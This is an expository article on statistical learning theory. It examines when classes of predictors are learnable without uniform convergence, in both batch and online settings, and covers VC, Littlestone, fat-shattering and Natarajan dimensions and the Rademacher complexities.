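# Learnability without uniform convergence, in online and batch learning

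## Learning, regret and uniform convergence

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when an algorithm can learn to predict from a finite amount of data. One of its oldest tools is uniform convergence. A class of predictors has this property when, on a large enough random sample, the average errors of all its members are simultaneously close to their true errors. Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first such result in the 1930s. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out which classes of yes-or-no predictors have the property, and these are exactly the classes that an algorithm can learn from random data. Beyond yes-or-no prediction, some problems are easy to learn even though uniform convergence fails completely.

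### Predictors, losses and random data

A predictor $h$ assigns each item in one set (photographs, say) a label from another set. A hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is a set of predictors fixed in advance, and the learner is an algorithm that has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in $\mathcal H$. An example $z=(x,y)$ is an item $x$ together with its correct label $y$, and a loss function $\ell(h,z)$ gives the penalty that $h$ incurs on it. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

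Each predictor $h$ defines a function that sends an example $z$ to $\ell(h,z)$, and the loss class is the collection of these functions. Uniform convergence is a property of the loss class. The difference between the loss class and the class of predictors hardly matters with two labels and the zero-one loss, because the loss of $h$ on $(x,y)$ is either $h(x)$ or $1-h(x)$, but it matters a great deal with many labels.

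A candidate $h$ need not be a predictor. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses a general setting due to Vapnik that needs only a set of candidates, a set of possible data points and a bounded loss. Clustering fits this setting. A candidate is a set of $k$ centres, a data point is a point in space, and the loss is the squared distance from the point to the nearest centre.

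In batch learning the data arrive together, as a sample $S$ of $n$ independent draws from a distribution $D$ that the learner does not know. Write $L_D(h)$ for the expected loss of $h$ on a new draw (its true error, under the zero-one loss) and $L_S(h)$ for its average loss on the sample. A class is batch learnable if some learner $A$ satisfies

$$\sup_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_S\, L_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}L_D(h)\Big)\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

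The definition takes a supremum over distributions because the learner does not know which one it faces and needs one rate that works for all of them. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a closely related definition that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, requires a small excess loss with high probability instead of on average. For bounded losses, the same classes are learnable under both definitions.

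The realizable case assumes that some member of the class fits all the data. The agnostic case makes no such assumption, so the labels may be noisy or follow a rule outside the class, and the learner competes with the best member, however bad that member is.

The obvious learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs a member of the class with the least average loss on the sample. Several members may tie, so ERM is a family of rules, one for each way of breaking ties.

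ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it outputs a member of $\mathcal H$. An improper learner may output any predictor, but it is still compared with the best member of $\mathcal H$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) remark in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, that "there is nothing improper" about improper learning. If the goal is to predict well, the predictor does not need to belong to $\mathcal H$.

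### Uniform convergence, and what follows from it

If a predictor is fixed before the data arrive, its average loss on the sample approaches its expected loss as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, for losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This bound does not apply directly to ERM, because ERM's predictor depends on the sample. Suppose $\mathcal H$ contains every labelling of the real line. Then for any sample, some member labels every sampled point correctly and every other point incorrectly. Its average loss is 0, but its true error is 1 if the distribution is continuous.

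Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds when

$$\sup_D\ \mathbb{E}_S\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|L_S(h)-L_D(h)\big|\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

The inner supremum makes this a far stronger condition than the law of large numbers for each $h$ separately. Finite classes always satisfy it. Summing Hoeffding's bound over all members shows that $n\ge \ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples keep every gap within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a gap of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, a thousand predictors require 2,120 examples and a million require 3,501, since this bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the class. For an infinite class the sum gives no useful bound, so other tools are needed.

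Suppose now that every gap on the sample is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $h_S$ be the output of ERM and $h$ any member of the class. Then

$$\begin{aligned}L_D(h_S)&\le L_S(h_S)+\varepsilon\\ &\le L_S(h)+\varepsilon\\ &\le L_D(h)+2\varepsilon .\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines follow from the small gaps, and the middle one holds because ERM minimises the average loss. ERM is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best member, so uniform convergence implies batch learnability, by ERM, for any bounded loss.

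Those three lines prove that small gaps are sufficient for learnability, not that they are necessary. The proof also needs much less than small gaps for every member, because it involves only two predictors. For the best member $h$, which does not depend on the sample, the ordinary law of large numbers is enough. For $h_S$, the proof needs only that the average loss is not much lower than the expected loss. The other members could have enormous gaps and the proof would still work, provided ERM never picks them. A learner other than ERM might not need the argument at all.

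### The online game

Online learning does not assume a random sample. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a learner plays $T$ rounds against an adversary. In round $t$ the adversary shows a point $x_t$, and the learner answers with a probability distribution over the labels. The adversary sees this distribution and then names the correct label $y_t$. The learner's loss is the probability it gave to wrong labels. The adversary may adapt to everything that has happened so far, and no assumption links later rounds to earlier ones.

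Under such conditions the learner may well lose often, so the sensible measure is comparative. The regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t,z_t)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h,z_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the learner's predictor in round $t$, possibly a randomised one. A class is online learnable if some learner's worst-case regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average loss per round catches up with that of the best fixed member. In the realizable version the best member makes no mistakes, and the regret is simply the number of mistakes the learner makes.

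The online version of ERM is follow-the-leader, which in each round plays the member that has done best so far. Sometimes it works well. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) opens with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the adversary reveals its own number, and the loss is the squared difference. Here follow-the-leader guesses the average of the past numbers, which keeps the regret below $4+4\ln T$, or about 32 after a thousand rounds.

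With labels, though, follow-the-leader can fail even on a class of two predictors, the constants "always 0" and "always 1". In each round, the adversary predicts which constant the learner will play and chooses the other label. The learner is always wrong, while one of the two constants is right in at least half of the rounds, so after a thousand rounds the regret is at least 500. The same strategy works against every deterministic learner, which is why the game allows random predictions. A learner that randomises between the two constants, with weights that shrink exponentially in the number of mistakes each has made, has a regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln 2}$, or about 19 after a thousand rounds. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2022) compares the batch and online theories and finds that the lack of a role for ERM in the online theory is a conspicuous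 difference between them.

### Rademacher complexity and its sequential version

Checking uniform convergence straight from the definition is awkward, because the true error appears in it. Rademacher complexity removes the true error. Draw $n$ examples from $D$, attach to each a fair random sign $\sigma_t$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and see how well the loss class can line up with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)=\sup_D\ \mathbb{E}\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,\ell(h,z_t).$$

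The signs are random noise, independent of the data. If, however the signs are drawn, some member has high loss where the sign is $+1$ and low loss where it is $-1$, the class is rich enough to match noise, and a good fit to the data is poor evidence that a member will do well on new data. For a class with a single member, $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ is 0. If the loss is zero-one and the class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, the supremum is the fraction of signs that are $+1$. Its expected value is one half, which is the largest value any class can reach. Uniform convergence holds exactly when $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ goes to zero.

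For the online game the examples must be able to react. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, arrange them in a complete binary tree of depth $T$ with an example at every node. The signs trace a path down from the root, going right after $+1$ and left after $-1$, so the example in round $t$ is a function $z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})$ of the earlier signs. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

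$$\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_T(\mathcal H)=\sup_{\text{trees}}\ \mathbb{E}\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t\,\ell\big(h,z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big).$$

If every level of the tree carries a single example, the signs don't affect the data. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* that the sequential complexity then reduces to the classical one. The sequential complexity is therefore never smaller than the classical one.

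Sequential uniform convergence is the matching property of the data. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_T$ come from any random process, in which the distribution of each example may depend on all the earlier ones, and require

$$\sup_{\text{processes}}\ \mathbb{E}\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\ell(h,Z_t)-\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big)\Big)\Big|\to 0 .$$

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari showed that the one-sided version of the gap is at most twice the sequential Rademacher complexity, which is defined using the trees, and that a matching lower bound holds for the worst-case process.

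Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, reach an equivalent property through a sampling game. An adversary presents a stream of items to a sampler, which keeps or discards each one, and the adversary sees every decision before it chooses the next item. A class satisfies the adversarial uniform law of large numbers if some sampler can, with high probability, keep a sample on which every member's average is within $\varepsilon$ of its average over the whole stream. The sample size may depend on $\varepsilon$ and the chance of failure, but not on the length of the stream. Their motivating example is a navigation app that measures traffic and then sends drivers down quieter roads, which changes the traffic it measures.

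Both complexities above are divided by the number of examples, $n$ or $T$, here and in what follows. Papers differ on this, sometimes within a single paper. The abstract by Hanneke and colleagues describes a class whose sequential Rademacher complexity is "unbounded", but the definition in the body of the paper divides by $T$, so the complexity cannot exceed one half for the zero-one loss. The undivided sum grows without bound. After the division, a complexity is "large" if it stays above some fixed positive number as the data grow. Regret is a total here, although Dawid and Tewari average it, as do Block and colleagues. A total regret of order $\sqrt T$ thus corresponds to a complexity of order $1/\sqrt T$.

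### Thresholds on a line

Two whole numbers measure how rich a class with two labels is. One is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a class can label some set of $2n$ points in every possible way, no learner can reliably learn the class from $n$ examples, because the labels of the points it has seen carry no information about the labels of the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for any learner with $n$ examples, there is a distribution that some member of the class fits perfectly and on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's predictor has a true error of at least 1/8.

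The Littlestone dimension, which dates to Nick Littlestone's 1988 work, replaces the set of points with a tree. Each internal node of a complete binary tree holds a point, and the two edges below it carry different labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree where, for every path from root to leaf, some member of the class fits all the labels on that path. The definition works for any number of labels. If a two-label class labels a set of points in all possible ways, using a different point from the set for each level gives such a tree, so the class's Littlestone dimension is at least its VC dimension.

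It can be much larger, as the thresholds show. For each real number $a$, let $h_a(x)$ be 1 if $x<a$ and 0 otherwise. The class can label any single point either way, but for two points $c_1<c_2$, no threshold gives 0 to $c_1$ and 1 to $c_2$. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

Thresholds between 0 and 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, because binary search gives a shattered tree of every depth. The root of the tree is the point $1/2$. The label 1 there means that the threshold lies to the right, so the next point is $3/4$. After the label 0, the next point is $1/4$. Each label halves the interval of thresholds that fit all the labels so far, and the interval never becomes empty.

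In the online game, the adversary can always ask about the midpoint of the interval of thresholds consistent with the labels so far, and pick the label by a fair coin toss. Any learner then errs in half the rounds on average, even though some threshold is right in all of them. On random data, the same class is about as easy to learn as an infinite class can be. In the realizable case, ERM needs only $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples to have a true error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, or 74 examples for an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

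The two Rademacher complexities differ just as sharply. If every point has label 0, the loss of $h_a$ at $x$ is 1 exactly when $x<a$. For points fixed in advance, the best threshold selects the points, counting from the left, whose signs have the highest sum. This sum is the maximum of a random walk, and its average divided by $n$ is about $0.8/\sqrt n$, or 0.008 for ten thousand examples. On the binary-search tree, each sign determines which point comes next, so some threshold has loss 1 at exactly the rounds where the sign is $+1$. Half the signs are $+1$ on average, so the sequential complexity equals one half for every $T$.

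The infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds depends on idealised real numbers. A shattered tree of depth $d$ needs $2^d$ different predictors, so a class with $N$ members has Littlestone dimension at most $\log_2 N$. Thresholds stored as 64-bit numbers therefore have dimension at most 64, and an adversary can force an optimal learner to make at most 64 mistakes.

With two labels and the zero-one loss, finite VC dimension is equivalent both to batch learnability and to uniform convergence. Finite Littlestone dimension is likewise equivalent to online learnability and to the online form of uniform convergence. With many labels, the Littlestone dimension still bounds the learner's mistakes in the realizable game. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes on a class of dimension $d$, however many labels there are.

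### From low regret to low error

An online learner is also useful on random data. Run it on the sample as though the examples were the moves of an adversary. In round $t$ it holds a predictor $h_t$ that depends only on the first $t-1$ examples, so $z_t$ is a fresh test of it, and the expected value of $\ell(h_t,z_t)$ equals that of $L_D(h_t)$. Adding up the rounds and using the bound on the regret gives

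$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\,L_D(h_t)\ \le\ \inf_{h\in\mathcal H}L_D(h)+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ is the worst-case regret. The left-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that the learner picks at random from $h_1,\dots,h_T$. If the loss is convex, the learner can output the average of the $h_t$ instead, and Jensen's inequality gives the same bound. Converting an online learner into a batch learner in this way is called online-to-batch conversion. For example, a learner that makes at most five mistakes on realizable data becomes a batch learner whose expected error after a thousand examples is at most 0.005.

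Each predictor is evaluated on an example that was not used to choose it, so the proof needs only the expectation of one loss at a time and never takes a supremum over the class. Every online learnable class is therefore batch learnable, whether or not uniform convergence holds. The converse is false, because the thresholds are batch learnable but not online learnable.

According to *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026), Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth converted mistake bounds into batch guarantees in 1994, and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave the general framework ten years later. *Online Learning* claims that online algorithms can recover virtually any optimal guarantee of offline optimisation, and for convex losses with bounded slope the conversion does reach the optimal rate of $1/\sqrt T$. However, the 2026 paper gives a case where the conversion leaves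 a factor of $\log n$ in the bound that is known to be suboptimal. This extra factor affects the exact rate but not whether a class is learnable.

### A separation that comes for free

The simplest way to get learnability without uniform convergence is to take any class for which uniform convergence fails and add one predictor whose loss is lower than that of every other member on every possible example. Vapnik already knew this trivial construction, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it to show what a worthwhile counterexample has to avoid.

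For example, let the class contain all labellings of the interval from 0 to 1, each with loss $1/2$ for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Add a predictor that declines to answer and always has loss $1/4$. ERM picks this predictor on every sample, so its excess loss is exactly zero. The class is learnable only because the learner can make this choice without consulting the data. Uniform convergence still fails. Suppose the points are drawn uniformly from the interval and the correct label is always 0. For any sample, some labelling gives 0 to the sampled points and 1 to all the others. Its average loss on the sample is $1/2$ and its expected loss is 1, so the largest gap is at least $1/2$ for every $n$. The Rademacher complexity stays at or above $1/4$ for the same reason.

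This cannot happen in ordinary binary classification. If the class can label some set of points in every possible way, then for each of those points and either label, some member has zero loss, and no added predictor can do better. On any sample from those points, many members tie at zero loss, including the bad ones.

Vapnik wanted to exclude such cases, so he introduced a stronger requirement called strict consistency. For every level $c$, once we discard the candidates with expected loss below $c$, the least average loss on the sample among the rest must still approach their least expected loss. The flat-fee class fails at $c=1$ because every remaining candidate has an expected loss of 1, but one of them has a sample average of $1/2$. Vapnik proved that ERM is strictly consistent exactly when one-sided uniform convergence holds, meaning that expected losses never exceed sample averages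 by much. This seemed to settle the matter, apart from a few trivial exceptions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that strict consistency excludes too many problems. They give examples with convex losses in which ERM succeeds, uniform convergence fails, and no candidate dominates the rest. Strict consistency excludes these problems even though the learner must use its data to solve them. Researchers who ask for a non-trivial separation mean one of this kind.

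## Theorems under which learnability and uniform convergence coincide

In binary classification with the zero-one loss, no learner can learn a class that lacks uniform convergence, so this setting has no counterpart to the convex examples of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Much the same holds for bounded real-valued functions and for any finite number of labels, though the result becomes less precise as the number of labels grows.

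### Two labels and random data

The classical theorem, in the form that Dawid and Tewari give it, makes five properties of a class of two-label predictors equivalent under the zero-one loss:

- the class is batch learnable;
- ERM learns it;
- uniform convergence holds;
- its Rademacher complexity goes to zero;
- its VC dimension is finite.

According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper linked the VC dimension, uniform convergence and ERM, and Blumer and colleagues extended the link to PAC learning.

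The proof that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence reduces an infinite class to a finite one. It replaces the true error with the average loss on a second sample of $n$ fresh examples. The difference between the two averages depends only on how the members of the class label the $2n$ points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ labels $m\ge d$ points in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways. For $d=10$ and $m=1{,}000$, that is at most about $2\times10^{24}$ labellings, out of roughly $10^{301}$ possible ones. The logarithm of the count grows like $d\log n$, while the exponent in Hoeffding's bound grows like $n$, so the argument for finite classes still works.

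The rates are known up to constant factors. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, collect them. In the agnostic case, an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes

$$n\ \asymp\ \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, and every ERM rule achieves this. Uniform convergence to within $\varepsilon$ takes the same order of examples for every class of VC dimension $d$. In the realizable case any learner needs at least order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, and ERM needs at most order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

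Even when the theorem makes the two properties equivalent, their gaps can go to zero at different rates. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, and leaving out constants and $\delta$, ERM on realizable data needs about $460d$ examples, and uniform convergence needs about $10{,}000d$.

### Two labels and an adversary

The online theorem is similarly an equivalence. For two-label classes and the zero-one loss, a class is online learnable if and only if its Littlestone dimension $d_L$ is finite, and this is equivalent to its sequential Rademacher complexity going to zero and to sequential uniform convergence. Alon and colleagues added the adversarial law of large numbers to this list. The list does not include learnability by ERM, so the three-line argument for ERM needs a replacement.

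Rakhlin and colleagues supply one through the minimax theorem of game theory. Under mild conditions, the value of the game does not change if the adversary has to announce, in every round, the distribution from which it will draw the next example. The learner can then play the best response to that distribution. For any fixed member $h$, the learner's expected loss in the round is at most the expected loss of $h$, given the past. Summing over the rounds gives

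$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ \sup_{\text{processes}}\ \mathbb E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\mathbb E\big(\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big)-\ell(h,Z_t)\Big)\ \le\ 2T\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_T(\mathcal H).$$

The middle quantity is the (one-sided) sequential uniform convergence gap. The bound proves that a good learner exists but does not construct one, because the real learner does not see the announced distributions.

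Reading the random signs as sampling decisions connects the adversarial law to the same complexity. Suppose the sampler keeps each item of the stream on a fair coin toss, and write $\sigma_t=+1$ if it keeps item $t$ and $-1$ if it discards it. The adversary sees the earlier tosses, so item $t$ is a function of $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1}$, and the items form a tree of examples. The total loss of $h$ on the kept items minus its total loss on the discarded items equals $\sum_t\sigma_t\,\ell(h,z_t)$. If the sequential Rademacher complexity is small, every member of the class has nearly the same total loss on the kept and discarded items, so the kept items represent the whole stream. Further reductions extend this to samples of a fixed size.

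The sampler can therefore be very simple. Alon and colleagues show that

$$k(\varepsilon,\delta)=O\!\left(\frac{d_L+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

items are enough, however long the stream, and that a uniformly random subset achieves this. So does reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample as the stream goes by. This is the batch formula with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

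In 2009 Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed that the optimal regret is between order $\sqrt{d_LT}$ and order $\sqrt{d_LT\log T}$. Rakhlin and colleagues' derivation through sequential complexities left the same gap. The bound of Alon and colleagues also removed the logarithm, so the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$ for classes that satisfy the minimax theorem. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the proof relies on this assumption, and whether the sharp bound holds for every class is still open.

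### How random labels defeat the uniform law and every learner

Finite VC dimension is also necessary for both learnability and uniform convergence, and one construction shows both. If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for every sample size $n$ there is a set of $2n$ points that the class labels in every possible way. Choose the correct label of each point by a fair coin toss, then draw the examples uniformly from this set.

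After $n$ examples, at least $n$ of the $2n$ points remain unseen. Their labels are independent of the sample, so any prediction on them is wrong with probability one half, whether or not the learner is proper. The expected error is therefore at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. This error is averaged over the coin tosses, so some labelling gives an expected error of at least $\tfrac14$. A member of the class fits that labelling perfectly, so the excess error is also at least $\tfrac14$. A much larger set of points raises the bound towards $\tfrac12$.

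Uniform convergence fails on the same points, because some member of the class is right on the whole sample and wrong on the rest of the set, so its average loss on the sample is 0 and its true error is at least $\tfrac12$. Since $n$ was arbitrary, neither the learner's excess error nor the largest gap between average loss and true error goes to zero.

In online learning, a shattered tree replaces the shattered set. The adversary follows a random path down the tree, choosing each label by a fair coin toss, as in the binary search argument for thresholds. On a tree of depth $T$, the learner therefore makes $T/2$ mistakes in expectation, while some hypothesis in the class makes none.

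If the Littlestone dimension $d_L$ is finite and the number of rounds $T$ exceeds it, the adversary can walk down a shattered tree of depth $d_L$, staying at each node for $T/d_L$ rounds. It picks each label by a fair coin toss, then moves to the child given by the majority label. The learner errs half the time on average. The member of the class that gives the majority label at every node makes about $0.4\sqrt{T/d_L}$ fewer mistakes than the learner per node, or $0.4\sqrt{d_LT}$ fewer in all. With $d_L=5$ and $T=10{,}000$, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least about 89 against this adversary.

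In Rakhlin and colleagues' version of the argument, the random labels serve as the signs in the Rademacher complexity. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, predictors take values between them, and the loss is the absolute loss, which satisfies $|h(x)-y|=1-y\,h(x)$. If $y_t$ is a fair coin toss, the learner's expected loss is 1 in every round, whatever it predicts. The best predictor in the class has total loss $T-\sup_h\sum_ty_th(x_t)$, so the learner's expected regret is the expected value of $\sup_h\sum_ty_th(x_t)$. If the adversary also picks each $x_t$ from a tree according to the earlier labels, the best choice of tree makes this $T$ times the sequential Rademacher complexity of the predictors. An upper bound of twice that amount also holds, so the two bounds determine the optimal regret to within a factor of 2.

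One step in these results depends on having two labels and a zero-one loss. Uniform convergence fails when members of the class can be right and wrong in every pattern, and a learner fails when the labels are unpredictable. With two labels these conditions are the same, because every pattern of errors corresponds to a labelling. If the labels are $\pm 1$, the zero-one loss is $(1-y\,h(x))/2$, and a fair sign multiplied by $-y$ is still a fair sign, so the Rademacher complexity of the loss class is exactly half that of the predictors. With more labels, knowing that a member is wrong does not determine which label it gave. To produce a random pattern of errors, an adversary has to reveal labels that members actually use, and the learner may be able to infer the rest from just one of them.

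### The source of the data and the choice of learner

The support of the bad distribution in this argument depends on $n$, and its labelling depends on the learner. An infinite VC dimension thus means that for every learner and every sample size there is a bad distribution, but it implies nothing about a distribution fixed in advance.

The class of all labellings of the real line has infinite VC dimension. But on a source that produces only twenty different numbers, it behaves like a class of $2^{20}$ (about a million) predictors, for which Hoeffding's bound already gave a sample size of about 3,500.

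The equivalence can fail for a single fixed distribution. Let each member of a class give the label 1 to some finite set of numbers between 0 and 1 and the label 0 to all others, and draw the points uniformly from the interval. Every member predicts 0 with probability one, so all of them have the same expected loss, and a learner that outputs any member has zero excess loss. But uniform convergence fails. If the correct label is always 0, the member that gives the label 1 to exactly the sampled points has an average loss of 1 on the sample and an expected loss of 0, which is the largest possible gap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires learning under every distribution. The class has infinite VC dimension, so for any learner and any sample size, there is some other distribution on which the learner does badly.

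*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* interprets the theorem as relating four quantities: the VC dimension, the sample size, the accuracy and the confidence. None of them describes the source of the data or the algorithm. So the theorem does not imply that a neural network will do badly on photographs if it belongs to a class whose VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples. If the network does well, the theorem does not imply that uniform convergence is the reason.

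### Bounded real-valued functions

For real-valued predictors, shattering is defined at a scale, because two functions may differ by too little to matter. A class $\mathcal F$ shatters points $x_1,\dots,x_d$ at scale $\gamma$ if there are levels $r_1,\dots,r_d$ such that, for every assignment of signs to the points, some $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies $f(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma/2$ wherever the sign is $+$ and $f(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma/2$ wherever it is $-$. The fat-shattering dimension $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is the largest number of points that $\mathcal F$ shatters at scale $\gamma$. When the functions take only the values 0 and 1 and $\gamma<1$, this is the VC dimension.

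For the class of functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, two points shattered at scale $\gamma$ must lie at least $\gamma$ apart, because some function in the class must fall by $\gamma$ between them. The dimension at scale 0.1 is therefore 11. It is finite at every positive scale but grows without limit as the scale shrinks to 0.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, prove an equivalence that holds at each scale separately. Say that a class satisfies uniform convergence at scale $\gamma$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a large enough sample brings the largest difference between the sample average and the expected value of $f(x)$ down to $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The required size must not depend on the distribution. (They state this for the functions themselves and not for their losses.) Say that it is agnostically learnable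 at scale $\gamma$ if some learner's excess absolute loss comes down to $\gamma+\varepsilon$ in the same sense. For every bounded class and every $\gamma>0$, the following are equivalent:

- the class is agnostically learnable at scale $\gamma/2$;
- it satisfies uniform convergence at scale $\gamma$;
- its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above $\gamma$.

The class of all functions with values between 0 and $\gamma$ shows where the factor of 2 comes from. No two of its functions differ by more than $\gamma$ at any point, so every gap is at most $\gamma$, and gaps of that size occur. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts $\gamma/2$ has an excess loss of at most $\gamma/2$. The excess loss of ERM can be twice as large, because if all the targets are 0, ERM may output a function that is 0 on the sample and $\gamma$ everywhere else. So even where an equivalence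 theorem holds, ERM need not be the best learner at a fixed scale.

The result took nearly thirty years to reach its final form. In 1997 Alon, Ben-David and colleagues showed that a finite dimension at scale $\gamma$ gives uniform convergence at a larger scale $c\gamma$, with $c \ge 10$. Bartlett and Long showed that any $c>2$ is enough. In 2001 Long found the right scale for learning, but with a sample size of order $d/\varepsilon^3$ up to logarithms, where $d=\mathrm{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$. Aiyer and colleagues found the right scale for uniform convergence and reduced the sample size to order $d/\varepsilon^2$, also up to logarithms.

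Earlier proofs lost a factor of 2 because they first bounded the number of functions that are far apart from each other, then used that bound to get a cover, a finite list of functions that comes close to every member on the given points. The new proof constructs the cover directly. It turns each $f$ into a partial two-label function, which is $+1$ where $f$ is at least $\gamma/2$, $-1$ where $f$ is at most $-\gamma/2$, and undefined in between. These partial functions have VC dimension at most $d$, and by a known result, they can be completed on any $n$ points to at most $n^{O(d\log n)}$ full ones. Each completed function confines $f$ to a smaller range at every point. Each repetition of this step halves the excess over $\gamma/2$, and the logarithm of the size of the cover grows only like $\log^2n$, which is slow enough to use the same comparison with a second sample as in the binary case.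 The other direction again uses a uniform distribution on a large shattered set.

If the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, the class is learnable and uniform convergence holds in the ordinary sense. The theorem requires the agnostic setting because, in noiseless regression, some classes with infinite fat-shattering dimension are learnable.

Rakhlin and colleagues had earlier proved the sequential counterpart. They define the sequential fat-shattering dimension by replacing the points and levels with trees of points and levels, and the choice of signs with a path. For functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and the absolute loss, they prove that online learnability, vanishing sequential Rademacher complexity, sequential uniform convergence and a finite sequential fat-shattering dimension at every scale are equivalent. Their bounds contain extra logarithms of $T$. Block and colleagues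 later bounded the sequential Rademacher complexity without these logarithms, at order $T^{-1/2}\int_0^1\sqrt{\mathrm{fat}_\delta}\,d\delta$.

Rakhlin and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale with thresholds on $[0,1]$. Replacing the sudden drop from 1 to 0 in each threshold with a straight ramp of slope $K$ makes the class online learnable. A node of a shattered tree at scale $\alpha$ needs two surviving ramps whose positions differ by at least $\alpha/K$, so the depth is at most $\log_2(1+K/\alpha)$. For ramps of width 0.01 ($K=100$) and a scale of 0.1, the binary search that defeats every learner of thresholds ends after at most nine steps.

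### Finitely many labels

With more than two labels, the VC dimension has two natural generalisations, both due to Balas Natarajan in the late 1980s. The Natarajan dimension $d_N$ is the size of the largest set of points that can each be assigned two different labels so that the class realises every way of choosing between them. The graph dimension $d_G$ is the size of the largest set of points that can each be assigned one reference label so that, for every subset, some member of the class matches the reference labels on that subset and differs from them at every other point. The graph dimension is therefore the VC dimension of the zero-one loss class, and it is never smaller than the Natarajan dimension. With two labels, both equal the VC dimension.

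The graph and Natarajan dimensions can differ with only four predictors on two points. Suppose the labels are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the predictors give the pairs $(a,a)$, $(a,b)$, $(c,a)$ and $(b,c)$. With $a$ as the reference at both points, every pattern of right and wrong occurs, so the graph dimension is 2. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because a dimension of 2 would require the four pairs to combine two labels at the first point with two at the second, and three labels appear at the first point. Only one predictor gives $c$ at the first point, so a learner that sees $c$ there can infer the label of the second.

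The Natarajan dimension $d_N$ gives a lower bound on the number of examples every learner needs, because a set with two competing labels per point is a binary problem, to which the coin-toss argument applies. The graph dimension $d_G$ gives an upper bound for ERM, because the loss class consists of two-valued functions, to which the binary theorem applies. According to Daniely and colleagues, the number of examples needed in the agnostic case lies, up to constants, between $(d_N+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ and $(d_G+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

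Counting limits how far apart the two can be. If $n$ points witness the graph dimension, the class labels them in at least $2^n$ ways. A lemma of Natarajan's shows that a class with $k$ labels has at most $n^{d_N}k^{2d_N}$ labellings of $n$ points, so $n\le d_N(\log_2n+2\log_2k)$. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 1995 that

$$d_N\ \le\ d_G\ \le\ 4.67\,\log_2(k)\,d_N .$$

For a fixed finite $k$, a class is thus batch learnable exactly when either dimension is finite, or equivalently when uniform convergence holds. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) credits Natarajan with the characterisation for a bounded number of labels.

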